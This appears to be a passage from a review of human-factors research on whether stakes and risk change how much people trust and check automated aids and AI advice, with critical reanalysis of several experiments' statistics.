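A higher score on a risk questionnaire shows that participants noticed a difference. The experimenter also needs to know whether they connect the consequence with the decision she is studying. She could ask what would happen to them if they followed a wrong recommendation on the next trial. Someone threatened with having to repeat the session might well answer "probably nothing", which would suggest that they don't connect the threat with that decision.

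Researchers could test whether the consequence matters to people by having them do the same task without an aid at both levels of risk. If people take more care when the stakes are high, the consequence matters to them, and finding no effect of risk on how they use the aid would be informative. If they take no more care, the consequence may be too weak, and the experiment would reveal little about trust.

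The aid has to seem equally good at both levels. Participants may believe that it works less well in a storm or at a great height, even if its error rate stays the same. Asking them to estimate how often it is wrong would reveal this. The experimenter should repeat that question, and the one about felt risk, near the end of the session, because both answers may change as people gain experience.

The timing of the trust question matters too. When Wagner and colleagues asked people about the robot after the staged fire, 81% indicated that they must have trusted it because they had followed it. A trust rating that people work out from their own behaviour can't show whether trust and behaviour differ. Asking some participants for the rating just before they act, and others just afterwards, would show how much of the agreement between ratings and behaviour comes from this reasoning.

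## Whether trust predicts behaviour only when something is at stake

Some researchers argue that laboratory tasks must have consequences before trust will show in people's behaviour. This could mean that people check an aid more when a mistake has consequences for them, or that only then do their trust ratings predict what they do. The ramp experiment supports the claim that stakes change how much people check. There is much less evidence that trust ratings predict behaviour only when something is at stake, and it comes mostly from a statistical method called mediation analysis.

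### Checking more and acting on trust

Stakes also affected checking in *To (Dis)agree with Automation* (Onnasch, Hösterey and Fahrner, 2023), a later experiment at the same two virtual heights. Participants used an aid that carried out actions itself, and they monitored it significantly more at 70 metres than at half a metre. Some had to agree to each action, while others could only veto it. The researchers expected people with a veto to check more, because they would want good grounds for overruling the aid, but the type of aid made no clear difference.

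However, people's behaviour can differ without high stakes. On the ramp, the decision group checked less than the information group at both heights, and the gap was larger near the ground. If such differences appeared only when the stakes were high, the gap should have been larger at 70 metres.

The published ramp analysis compared average trust and average checking between the two heights, so it also leaves open whether trust ratings predicted checking better at height. To find out, a researcher would have to test whether more trusting people checked less, and whether this relationship was stronger at 70 metres.

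The driving experiment by Ebinger and colleagues has the same limitation. In the high-risk drive, average trust fell and monitoring rose, which they interpret as evidence that trust and behaviour adapt together. But heavy rain could make drivers watch the road more and, separately, make them rate the car lower.

There is a good theoretical reason to expect stakes to matter. Suppose Dina, Emil and Farah all use the mail-order shop's label program. Dina thinks it is right 80% of the time, Emil 90% and Farah 98%. Checking a label takes each of them €1 worth of time, and a parcel with a wrong label is lost.

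| Value of parcel | Dina's expected loss | Emil's expected loss | Farah's expected loss | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €2 | €0.40 | €0.20 | €0.04 | Nobody |
| €20 | €4 | €2 | €0.40 | Dina and Emil |
| €200 | €40 | €20 | €4 | All three |

None of them checks the €2 parcels, whatever their level of trust, because none has enough to lose. Trust does make a difference for the €20 parcels, where only Farah skips the check, but not for the €200 parcels, which even Farah checks. If people weigh the stakes in this way, trust should predict behaviour best when the stakes are moderate. An experiment that compares only low stakes with very high ones could find that trust predicts behaviour at neither level.

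### How mediation analysis works

According to many theories of trust in automation, people come to trust a reliable aid and depend on it because they trust it. Researchers use mediation analysis to estimate how much of reliability's effect on behaviour goes through trust.

Suppose a hospital tests two alarms that warn nurses when a patient is about to climb out of bed. One is right 60% of the time and the other 90%.

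1. Measure the effect of reliability on trust. Say that nurses with the better alarm rate their trust 2 points higher on a scale from 1 to 7.
2. Measure the relationship between trust and behaviour among nurses who have the same alarm. Say that each extra point of trust goes with answering 5 more alarms out of 100.
3. Multiply the two numbers. The better alarm leads nurses to answer 2 × 5 = 10 more alarms out of 100 by way of trust.

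The 10 extra alarms are the indirect effect. If nurses with the better alarm answer 25 more alarms in total, the other 15 are the direct effect, which does not go through trust, so trust partially mediates the effect of reliability.

The second step has to compare nurses with the same alarm. Otherwise, trust and answering could rise together because the better alarm increases both, even if trust had no effect on answering.

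The size of an indirect effect can depend on circumstances. A variable moderates an effect if the effect depends on it (Hayes and Preacher, *Conditional Process Modeling*, 2013). In an example from Preacher, Rucker and Hayes, students' interest in mathematics affected how talented their teachers thought they were, which in turn affected the students' performance. The strength of that indirect effect depended on how good the students thought they were at mathematics.

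Risk could moderate the indirect effect of the bed alarm. Suppose a patient who falls could break a hip on one ward, while the beds on another are so low that a fall is harmless. The better alarm raises trust by 2 points on both wards. On the first ward, each point of trust still goes with 5 more answered alarms, so the indirect effect is 2 × 5 = 10. On the second, nurses answer whenever they are free, regardless of how much they trust the alarm, so the indirect effect is 2 × 0 = 0. A mediation analysis should show this pattern if trust predicts behaviour only when something is at stake.

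### A flight task with a threat

Chancey, Bliss and colleagues (2017), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, looked for this pattern in an experiment with 88 people. Participants flew a simulated aircraft and responded to an alarm system as a second task. Everyone used the alarm at 90% and 60% reliability. For some participants it was prone to false alarms, and for others it was prone to misses. The experimenters told the high-risk group, but not the low-risk group, that they would have to stay longer without extra pay if they performed poorly.

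Participants rated their trust in the alarm's performance (what it does), process (how it works) and purpose (why it was built). In his dissertation on the same experiment, *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (2016), Chancey wrote that trust mediates behaviour only when a person faces a salient choice about whether to depend on the alarm and recognises a risk.

When an alarm sounds, the pilot has to choose between dealing with it and continuing to fly. There is no such choice while the alarm is silent, so the pilot may rely on it without deciding to. Chancey therefore expected trust to mediate compliance (acting when the alarm sounds) but not reliance (not acting while it is silent).

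In the dissertation, the risk is that a pilot who doesn't depend on the alarm will ignore a real warning, while in the article it is that a pilot who does depend on it will interrupt her work for a false one. The article's version fits the usual definition of trust better, because it makes the pilot vulnerable to the alarm's mistakes. The threat of a longer session could cover both risks, since either error might count as poor performance.

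False alarms affected compliance but not reliance, and misses affected reliance but not compliance. Trust mediated the effect of false alarms on compliance, but a Bayesian analysis favoured the conclusion that it did not mediate the effect of misses on reliance. These results fit Chancey's idea that trust matters when people face a salient choice.

Chancey and colleagues report that, overall, false alarms affected compliance indirectly through trust. The risk groups differed when they analysed the parts of trust separately. In the high-risk group only, false alarms affected compliance through trust in the alarm's purpose, and reliance through trust in its process. These results are more specific than the ramp experimenters' summary of the study, which says that trust mediated compliance only under high risk.

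False alarms affected reliance through trust but had no overall effect on reliance. This can happen if two effects cancel out. For example, false alarms might make a pilot trust the system less and so watch the instruments more, but they might also leave her less time to do so.

Chance is another possible explanation. With three parts of trust and two behaviours, there are six possible indirect effects of false alarms in each risk group. If none were real and the tests were independent, the probability of at least one significant result in a group would be about 26%, and of two or more about 3%. The two significant results in the high-risk group are therefore unlikely to be due to chance alone, but it would be unwise to rely on which parts of trust produced them.

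Finding a significant indirect effect in one group but not in the other does not establish that the effects differ, and the same is true of the results for trust and checking on the ramp. To support the claim about risk, researchers need to test the difference between the two indirect effects directly.

Such a test needs a lot of data, and this experiment had only 88 people, half in each risk group. If the experimenters also divided the two types of alarm equally, only about 22 people in each risk group had the type prone to false alarms. A simple correlation among 22 people has to reach about .42 to be significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate relationship in the low-risk group.

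The dissertation also reports that false alarms first affected trust in the alarm's performance, which then affected the other parts of trust and finally behaviour. This order is plausible because people can see an alarm's mistakes more easily than its designers' intentions. But if people rate all three parts of trust at the same time, the ratings cannot show which part changed first.

### Paid by the point, but no mediation

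Two earlier studies did not find that trust mediated people's responses to alarms. In one, Bustamante (2009) used structural equation models, which estimate several paths between variables at once, and found little evidence that an alarm's characteristics affected people's responses through trust. He did not vary the risk.

The other was an experiment by Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Is Operators’ Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?* (2010). Their 56 participants worked in a simulated chemical plant, where they ordered chemicals and decided which containers of the finished product to repair. A red light signalled a faulty container. Each participant had one of five alarm systems, whose red lights were correct 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. Participants could not check a container before deciding whether to repair it.

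Participants first practised on 100 containers and heard a sound whenever they made a mistake, so they could learn how good the alarm was. They then estimated its reliability and did both tasks together for two 13-minute blocks. Wiczorek and Manzey analysed behaviour in the second block and trust ratings from just before it.

Perceived reliability predicted how often people responded to a red light, with a correlation of .65. The correlation for trust was .35, and trust did not significantly mediate the effect of perceived reliability. Wiczorek and Manzey conclude that people's responses depended more on reasoning about the most efficient strategy than on trust.

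Mistakes in this experiment did have a consequence. Participants received €7 plus a bonus of up to €8, and earned €13.10 on average. They gained 2 points for each correct decision about a container and lost 2 for each wrong one. They saw about 195 containers over the two blocks. If perfect monitoring would have earned half of the maximum bonus, a mistake cost

4 points × (€4 ÷ 390 points) ≈ €0.04.

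Four cents is very little, but the payment was real and depended on every decision. The ramp experimenters cite this study as an example of creating risk through performance pay, but elsewhere in the same paper they use it as evidence that trust doesn't mediate behaviour when there is no risk. It can't support both points. If performance pay counts as risk, the study shows that risk is not always enough to produce detectable mediation. If four cents is too little to count, the experimenters need to indicate how much would be enough. Otherwise, anyone could explain away a failure to find mediation by saying the stakes were too low.

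Participants' choices roughly followed the payoffs. With equal gains and losses, repairing a container is the better choice if the alarm is more likely to be right than wrong. People responded to more than 90% of red lights when 70% or 90% of them were correct, and to far fewer when the alarm was less reliable.

However, participants did not behave fully rationally. With the less reliable alarms, they responded to about the same share of red lights as they thought were correct. If 30% of red lights are correct, ignoring them all earns an average of 0.8 points per light, while responding to a random 30% earns 0.32.

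Low stakes are one possible reason for the lack of mediation, and the pattern of trust ratings is another. Trust was lowest for the alarm that was right half the time, and higher for both better and worse alarms. Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that people were rating how predictable the alarm was. Someone whose alarm is wrong nine times out of ten can be fairly confident that the next red light is false. She may therefore give it a higher trust rating than someone whose alarm is right half the time, even though she has good reason to respond less often. A standard mediation analysis will tend to underestimate the role of trust when ratings follow this pattern, however much is at stake.

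Wiczorek and Manzey also tested trust more strictly than Chancey and colleagues did. They started from the reliability that people perceived rather than the alarm's actual error rate, so they were testing whether trust explained anything beyond a person's own estimate of how often the alarm was right. If trust is largely such an estimate, it may have little left to explain.

Their published correlations allow a rough calculation. The correlation between perceived reliability and trust was .30. Among people who perceived the same reliability, the relationship between trust and responding falls from .35 to about .17. The indirect effect in standardised units is therefore

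0.30 × 0.17 ≈ 0.05,

out of a total effect of 0.65. An approximate 95% confidence interval runs from −0.03 to 0.13. The data are compatible with no mediation, but also with trust carrying up to a fifth of the effect.

### Mediation without a threat

An earlier experiment by Chancey's group also complicates the idea that trust mediates behaviour only under risk. In *The Role of Trust as a Mediator* (Chancey, Bliss and colleagues, 2015), 44 people flew a simulated aircraft with the help of an alarm system. The researchers varied the alarm's reliability and whether it was prone to false alarms or misses, but not the stakes. Trust partially mediated the effect of reliability on how often people agreed with the system, but not its effect on how fast they reacted.

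The experimenters measured trust halfway through the session, so that the ratings came before the behaviour they were supposed to explain. Chancey (2013) writes in his master's thesis on this experiment, *The Role of Trust as a Mediator*, that several recent studies that took account of this order had failed to confirm that trust mediated behaviour. Chancey and colleagues still advise against assuming that trust is the main link between an alarm's errors and people's responses.

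Flying even a simulated aircraft may feel risky, and participants may have wanted to do well, but the same would apply to the low-risk group in the 2017 experiment, who did a similar task without a threat. It seems safer to say that stakes may strengthen the relationship between trust and behaviour than that the relationship exists only when there are stakes.

### One trust measure out of several

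The most recent evidence comes from the third study in Hösterey's dissertation, which used mediation models to test whether measures of trust explained the relationship between an aid's reliability and people's behaviour. Only one measure, a single question about trust, did so, and only under risk. He concludes that situational risk is necessary for trust measures to predict behaviour, but that even under risk they are of limited use as a substitute for measuring behaviour.

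Hösterey and Chancey's group both found mediation under risk that they did not find without it, which is encouraging. But Chancey's group found indirect effects through parts of a questionnaire, whereas Hösterey found one only through a single question. The evidence would be more convincing if the same measure had shown mediation in both studies.

It also matters that Hösterey's other trust measures failed to predict behaviour under risk. If he used two measures, as in the ramp experiment, and tested each with and without risk, he ran four tests. Even if no effect were real, the chance of at least one significant result would be about 19%, and higher with more measures. A result that appears with only one of several measures needs to be replicated in a new sample by researchers who name that measure in advance.

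However, a single question could predict behaviour better than a longer questionnaire because someone answering "How much do you trust the aid?" may consider whether she would let it work unchecked today. On a longer questionnaire, she also judges things that may have little to do with her next decision, such as whether the system is deceptive. But if she answers the single question this way, it partly measures her intention to rely on the aid, and it is less surprising that an intention predicts behaviour.

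### Changing trust directly

Even a well-replicated indirect effect would not prove that trust caused the behaviour. Experimenters can set how reliable each person's alarm is, but they only measure how much the person trusts it, and something else may influence both trust and behaviour. For example, a nurse who fears being blamed for a fall might rate the bed alarm as important and trustworthy, and also answer it every time. On a ward where falls are harmless, she would have no such fear, so trust and answering might no longer be correlated. It would then look as if trust affects behaviour only under risk, even if fear of blame had produced the correlation.

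Reliability can also affect behaviour through people's sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's own actions and their effects, rather than through trust. In *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking* (2025), people pumped up virtual balloons that could burst, with help from automation whose reliability varied. They pumped more when the automation was more reliable. The indirect effect through agency was 0.55 pumps per balloon and the direct effect was 2.14, so agency accounted for about a fifth of the total effect.

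The published confidence interval for the indirect effect is narrow, from 0.42 to 0.70, but the analysis treated each unexploded balloon as a separate sample. Balloons pumped by the same person are not independent, so the true uncertainty is probably greater. If people who feel in control also report more trust, a study that measured only trust could wrongly attribute an effect of agency to trust.

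The same problem arises with safety feedback. Legler, Langer and colleagues (2025) studied people working alongside a robot and found that feedback reduced their trust and their safety-critical behaviour, and that trust mediated the effect on behaviour. Feedback could have made people more cautious by lowering their trust, or it could have taught them directly what is dangerous and lowered their trust as a side effect.

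A stronger experiment would change trust directly. Researchers could give all participants the same aid with the same record of errors, but tell half that it came from an experienced safety team and half that it came from a company trying to cut costs. They could also penalise half of each group meaningfully for mistakes. If trust affects behaviour only when something is at stake, the description should change how much people check only among those who face the penalty.

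The researchers would also have to ask participants how often they expected the aid to be wrong, because the description could change their estimates of its accuracy as well as their feelings about its makers. If trust is partly an estimate of accuracy, a change in those estimates would not invalidate the experiment, but measuring it would help to show which part of trust affected behaviour.

The experiment would need many more people than the studies so far. Suppose the description changes checking by half a standard deviation among people who face the penalty and not at all among the others. The researchers would need about 126 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect in the penalty group alone. They would need about 500 to have the same chance of showing that the effect differs between the two levels of risk.

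## When higher stakes increase reliance

People on the ramp checked their aid more when a fall would be worse, and people solving mazes accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus was larger. But higher stakes do not always reduce reliance. In an experiment published in June 2026, people with more to lose spent longer on each decision but followed more of an AI's wrong advice. They rated their trust in the AI about the same as people with less to lose did.

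### Diagnosing imaginary creatures

Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, had people diagnose "Blockies", computer-generated creatures made of eight blocks. Participants searched a picture of each creature, which Johnson called an X-ray, for symptoms in features such as posture and bone shape. Creatures with at least two symptoms had a made-up bone disease, and the rest were healthy.

Johnson recruited 60 people online and analysed data from 52. After a tutorial and some practice, they diagnosed 40 X-rays on their own. Then they diagnosed the same 40 in a different order, this time with a recommendation from an AI. The AI was right about 28 and wrong about 12. In pilot tests, people had not noticed that the X-rays were repeated.

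Johnson randomly assigned 24 of the 52 to low stakes and 28 to raised stakes. The low-stakes group expected a £1.50 bonus, which would shrink if their accuracy fell below 75%. The raised-stakes group expected £4.50, which would shrink if their accuracy fell below 90%. Johnson also told the low-stakes group that the disease was mild and easy to treat, and the raised-stakes group that it was life-threatening and needed invasive treatment. In the end, everyone received £4.50.

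Johnson had predicted that raised stakes would make people slower, more accurate, less trusting and less likely to follow wrong advice. Only the first prediction held. With the AI's help, the raised-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis (d = 0.44, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations) but were no more accurate. They also showed more overreliance, making more errors on the 12 X-rays that the AI got wrong (r = 0.27, a small to medium effect).

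The other results compare the medians of the two groups.

| Measure | Low stakes | Raised stakes | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI, rated after the task | 3.38 | 3.38 | .23 |
| Importance of the task, from 1 to 5 | 5 | 5 | .69 |
| Right first answers kept when the AI was wrong | 42% | 33% | .054 |
| Wrong first answers corrected when the AI was right | 61% | 67% | .51 |

A "first answer" is the diagnosis someone gave before seeing the AI's advice. Even at low stakes, people typically gave up more than half of their correct first answers when the AI's advice contradicted them.

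### Longer decisions that were not better

Johnson also tested whether people who took longer made better use of the AI. At low stakes, longer decisions went with keeping a right answer against wrong advice. For each standard deviation of extra time, the odds of keeping it were 3.09 times as high. Raised stakes multiplied that figure by 0.32, which gives

3.09 × 0.32 ≈ 0.99.

An odds ratio of 1 means no relationship, so when the stakes were raised, people who took longer were about as likely to keep a right answer as people who decided quickly.

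Suppose someone who takes an average amount of time at low stakes keeps 40% of her right answers. Johnson's estimates then imply the following percentages.

| Decision time | Low stakes | Raised stakes |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | 18% | 24% |
| Average | 40% | 24% |
| One standard deviation above average | 67% | 24% |

Johnson's estimates are good evidence that extra time helped people less when the stakes were raised, since the 95% interval for the multiplier runs from 0.13 to 0.78. The best estimate is that the benefit disappeared. The abstract goes further than the estimates by describing people at raised stakes as deferring more to wrong advice the longer they took, which would mean that extra time did harm.

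The benefit at low stakes was also smaller than it looks. When a person's first answer was wrong and the AI was right, longer decisions at low stakes were associated with lower odds of switching to the right answer (an odds ratio of 0.58). So people who took their time tended to stick to their first answer whether it was right or wrong. Effective checking should have led them to keep more of their right answers and correct more of their wrong ones. At raised stakes, people who took longer did neither, and the odds ratio for correcting a wrong answer was about 0.84.

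Extra time may not have caused any of this. Someone already inclined to reject the AI's advice may hesitate before doing so, in which case the disagreement causes the delay.

### How far to trust the result

The increase in overreliance only just reached significance, since an r of 0.27 with 52 people corresponds to a p-value of about .05. Johnson had predicted the opposite effect, and overreliance was the only one of three performance measures on which the groups differed. Another sample could easily produce a different result.

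The evidence that people took longer is also weaker than it seems. Johnson reports a significant difference, but a difference of 0.44 standard deviations between groups of 24 and 28 would normally give a p-value of about .12. Either one of the published figures is wrong or Johnson calculated the effect size in an unusual way.

It is unclear whether the raised stakes felt higher to participants. Both groups rated the task's importance at a median of 5 out of 5, so the raised-stakes group had almost no room to give a higher rating. The question also measured importance rather than what participants stood to lose, and a participant could think diagnosis is very important without caring much about £4.50.

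The bonus may have given some people in the raised-stakes group less reason to be careful. Suppose it depended on the 40 diagnoses with AI support and shrank in equal steps, reaching zero at 75% accuracy for raised stakes and 60% for low stakes. In the raised-stakes group, the fifth to tenth mistakes would cost 75p each and any further mistakes nothing. In the low-stakes group, the eleventh to sixteenth mistakes would cost 25p each. Someone who expected to make 12 mistakes would have no bonus left to lose at raised stakes, but would still have £1 to lose at low stakes.

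A person who followed the AI every time would have made exactly twelve mistakes and lost the whole £4.50. Participants had some warning, because the AI was wrong about 6 of the 20 X-rays in the tutorial set. The extra deference is therefore hard to explain as a plan to earn the bonus. Johnson acknowledges that a bonus for the whole task is a cruder incentive than a reward for each decision.

### Road hazards and military convoys

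Earlier experiments on risk and reliance also had mixed results. Perkins and colleagues (2010) gave people an aid that recommended driving routes, and varied the road hazards described in a cover story. People relied on the aid less when the hazards were worse. They may have wanted to be more careful, or they may have doubted that a route planner would know about the hazards.

Ebinger and colleagues mention other mixed results. In one decision task, people relied less on automated suggestions when wrong decisions cost more. In a driving game, people took over the controls more often when they met extreme events such as burning cars. Another study found no drop in reliance on navigation advice when the situation was riskier.

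Researchers often cite *Human–Human Reliance in the Context of Automation* (Lyons and Stokes, 2011) as evidence that risk can increase reliance on automation. Forty people chose routes for a military convoy, with guidance from a human adviser and information from an automated map. The convoy faced a low, moderate or high risk of attack. When the risk was high, people followed the human less, which suggests that they relied more on the map. But how much they said they intended to rely on each did not change with the risk.

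However, the human gave no reasons for his recommendation, and in the high-risk scenario it always contradicted the record of past attacks. People may have rejected his advice because it looked bad. The map of past attacks was also only information automation, so anyone who compared the adviser's route with it was verifying his advice. The result could therefore show that people check a human adviser more when the risk is high, rather than that they have more faith in machines.

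Lyons and Stokes also varied how likely an attack was rather than how bad it would be. The recorded attacks, unlike the height of the ramp, were evidence about which advice was right, so a change in risk gave people new reasons to prefer one source to the other.

For *In Automation We Trust?*, Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn (2016) gave the same task to 126 students. They were concerned that the original experiment was small and that the human's recommendations may not have been consistent across scenarios. In their version, each student chose once among a route that the map favoured, another that an intelligence officer recommended in a 30-second video, and a third that neither supported.

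Students who felt more at risk trusted the officer more (a standardised coefficient of .23), but they did not trust the map more or less. This may not contradict the earlier result, because Pearson and colleagues did not vary the risk. They asked students how risky the situation felt after they had chosen a route. A student who followed the officer had gone against the map, which showed more past attacks or enemy territory along his route. She might well feel more at risk because of what the map showed, and say she trusted the officer because she had just taken his advice.

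In their companion paper, *Differences in Trust between Human and Automated Decision Aids*, students followed the officer slightly more often than the map, but the difference was not significant. Trust ratings varied with perceived risk and workload, but route choice did not vary significantly with either. A single choice per person is a crude measure, so this is only weak evidence that perceived risk had no effect on reliance.

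Experience may also matter. *Leading the Convoy*, a follow-up to these experiments, reports that a military sample perceived the situation differently from civilians and made different decisions. Students may not know how to interpret a map of roadside bombs, even if they care a lot about the convoy.

### Poisonous mushrooms

A larger experiment found no clear effect of stakes in either direction. In *The Dynamics of Trust in XAI*, Abbaspour Onari, Baer and colleagues (2026) had 360 people classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous. Participants first practised on five mushrooms with an AI that showed its prediction and the features that had influenced it.

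In the main task, participants saw 20 new mushrooms without the AI's prediction. They could classify each one themselves or delegate the decision to the AI. A correct decision earned 15 points, and a wrong one lost either 10 or 25 points, depending on the group. Participants believed that their score could raise or lower their pay of £2.50 by up to £2.

In this study, "demonstrated trust" is the share of decisions that people delegated, which is a form of trust behaviour. "Perceived trust" is people's ratings of the AI, which is trust attitude. The larger penalty had no significant effect on delegation (p = .15) or on trust ratings after the task (p = .10).

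The published figures imply that the two groups' delegation rates differed by about 5 percentage points and a true difference of more than about 11 points is unlikely. The experiment therefore rules out a large effect of the penalty but not a modest one. The larger penalty may also have felt much like the smaller one, because both were points in the same game.

People delegated only 35% of the decisions to the AI, which was a poor strategy because the AI was right about 80% of the time and people were right in only 55% of the decisions they made themselves. The average scores per mushroom work out roughly as follows.

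| Penalty for a mistake | Delegating to the AI | Deciding alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 10 | 4 |
| 25 points | 7 | −3 |

A participant who knew these figures would have delegated every mushroom in both groups. The larger penalty made deciding alone worse, but delegating was already the better choice with the smaller penalty.

Abbaspour Onari and colleagues conclude that perceived and demonstrated trust are very different things, because most people said after the task that they tended to trust the AI, yet they had delegated only about a third of their decisions. That comparison is less clear than it sounds, because no particular percentage of delegated mushroom decisions corresponds to a rating of "I have a tendency to trust the model". It is better to compare participants with one another. Those who delegated more did give higher ratings, but delegation accounted for only about 1%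 of the variation in ratings after the task.

*Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk*, a review of studies of AI advice, describes a similar mismatch. When people reported less trust in an AI, their reliance on it did not consistently change to the same degree.

### Effort and effective checking

These results make more sense if we distinguish effort from effective checking. Higher stakes may lead people to try harder, but trying harder helps them catch an aid's errors only if they have a way to check whether it is right.

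Suppose the bookkeeper's program reads a smudged digit as a 3, and she thinks it could be an 8. She can look at the scan for five minutes and still not know. If the invoice is for the tax return, she may well look longer than if it were for the coffee fund, and then accept the 3 because she has nothing better. But if she can phone the supplier, the risk of a fine makes the call worthwhile, and she finds out which digit is right.

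In the rule for when checking is worthwhile, q is the chance that a check exposes an error. It is close to 1 for phoning the supplier and close to 0 for looking at the smudge again. For the ramp and the mazes, q was also high, because people could open two readings or trace the AI's path and know whether it was right.

Participants had no such test for a Blocky. They could download the tutorial and compare the X-ray with its examples, but they still had to judge by eye whether a posture or a bone was abnormal. Johnson suggests that the task's difficulty made people unsure of their own judgements. In the mushroom task, people could not check the AI at all, because they had to decide whether to delegate before they knew its answer.

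These results fit the explanation. Higher stakes led to more checking on the ramp and fewer accepted errors in the mazes, where a conclusive check was available. They did not improve decisions about Blockies or clearly change decisions about mushrooms, where no such check was available. But the explanation came after the results, and the experiments differ in many other ways. For example, the maze bonus depended on each answer, whereas the Blockies bonus depended on overall accuracy, and the aid on the ramp never made an error.

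### Why people might defer more

Participants had no good way to check the AI. That can explain why extra effort didn't help, but not why overreliance rose. Suppose a participant thinks she has a 40% chance of being wrong about an X-ray and that the AI has a 30% chance. If a mistake costs £1, her expected loss is 40p if she follows her own judgement and 30p if she follows the AI. If a mistake costs £10, the losses are £4 and £3. The AI is the better choice in both cases, so higher stakes alone give her no reason to switch.

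Something else must change with the stakes. Pressure may make people doubt themselves more than they doubt the AI. Johnson raises another possibility, that people defer to the AI to share responsibility. A participant who overrules the AI and misses a fatal disease has only herself to blame, but if she had followed its advice, she could feel that the mistake was partly the AI's. When the disease is mild, blame hardly matters and she may prefer her own judgement.

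The mushroom experiment gives this idea little support. Delegating a decision is the most direct way to hand over responsibility, yet people did not clearly delegate more when the penalty was larger. However, they were playing a game for points, and nobody would have blamed them for misclassifying a mushroom.

A third possibility is that the description of the disease made people more willing to diagnose it, because missing a case of a fatal disease may seem worse than raising a false alarm. If the AI mostly erred by classifying healthy creatures as diseased, people who had become more cautious would agree with more of its mistakes without being influenced by its advice. Johnson's measure of overreliance combines missed diseases and false alarms, and counting them separately would show whether this happened.

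An experiment could also test the main explanation directly. Researchers could give half of the participants a tool that measures any bone they click on, and raise the stakes for half of each group. If the explanation is right, higher stakes should lead people with the tool to measure more bones and follow wrong advice less often, while people without it should only take longer.

The researchers could test whether people defer to share the blame by telling some of the participants without the tool that a reviewer will see both their diagnosis and the AI's advice, and telling others that the reviewer will see only their diagnosis. If they do, higher stakes should increase deference more when the reviewer can see that the AI gave the same answer. If they defer because they doubt themselves, the increase should be the same whatever the reviewer sees.

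### Time as a measure of checking

Researchers often use decision time to measure how carefully people check an aid, because it is easy to record. It worked fairly well on the ramp, where decision time and checking rose together. In the Blockies experiment, people also took longer when the stakes were raised, but they followed more of the AI's wrong advice. A researcher who had recorded only decision times would have wrongly concluded that they relied on the AI less.

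Shorter times can also be misleading. Both of Johnson's groups were faster in the second round than in the first. They may have relied on the AI to save effort, but they had also already practised on 40 X-rays.

Time spent is therefore a poor measure of verification. The bookkeeper might look at a smudge for five minutes and learn nothing, when a one-minute phone call could give the exact amount. Researchers can learn more by recording which information people consult and whether it could have exposed a mistake. They should also measure how often people reject the aid's wrong advice and how often they accept its right advice, because someone who sticks to her own opinion regardless will do well on the first measure and badly on the second.
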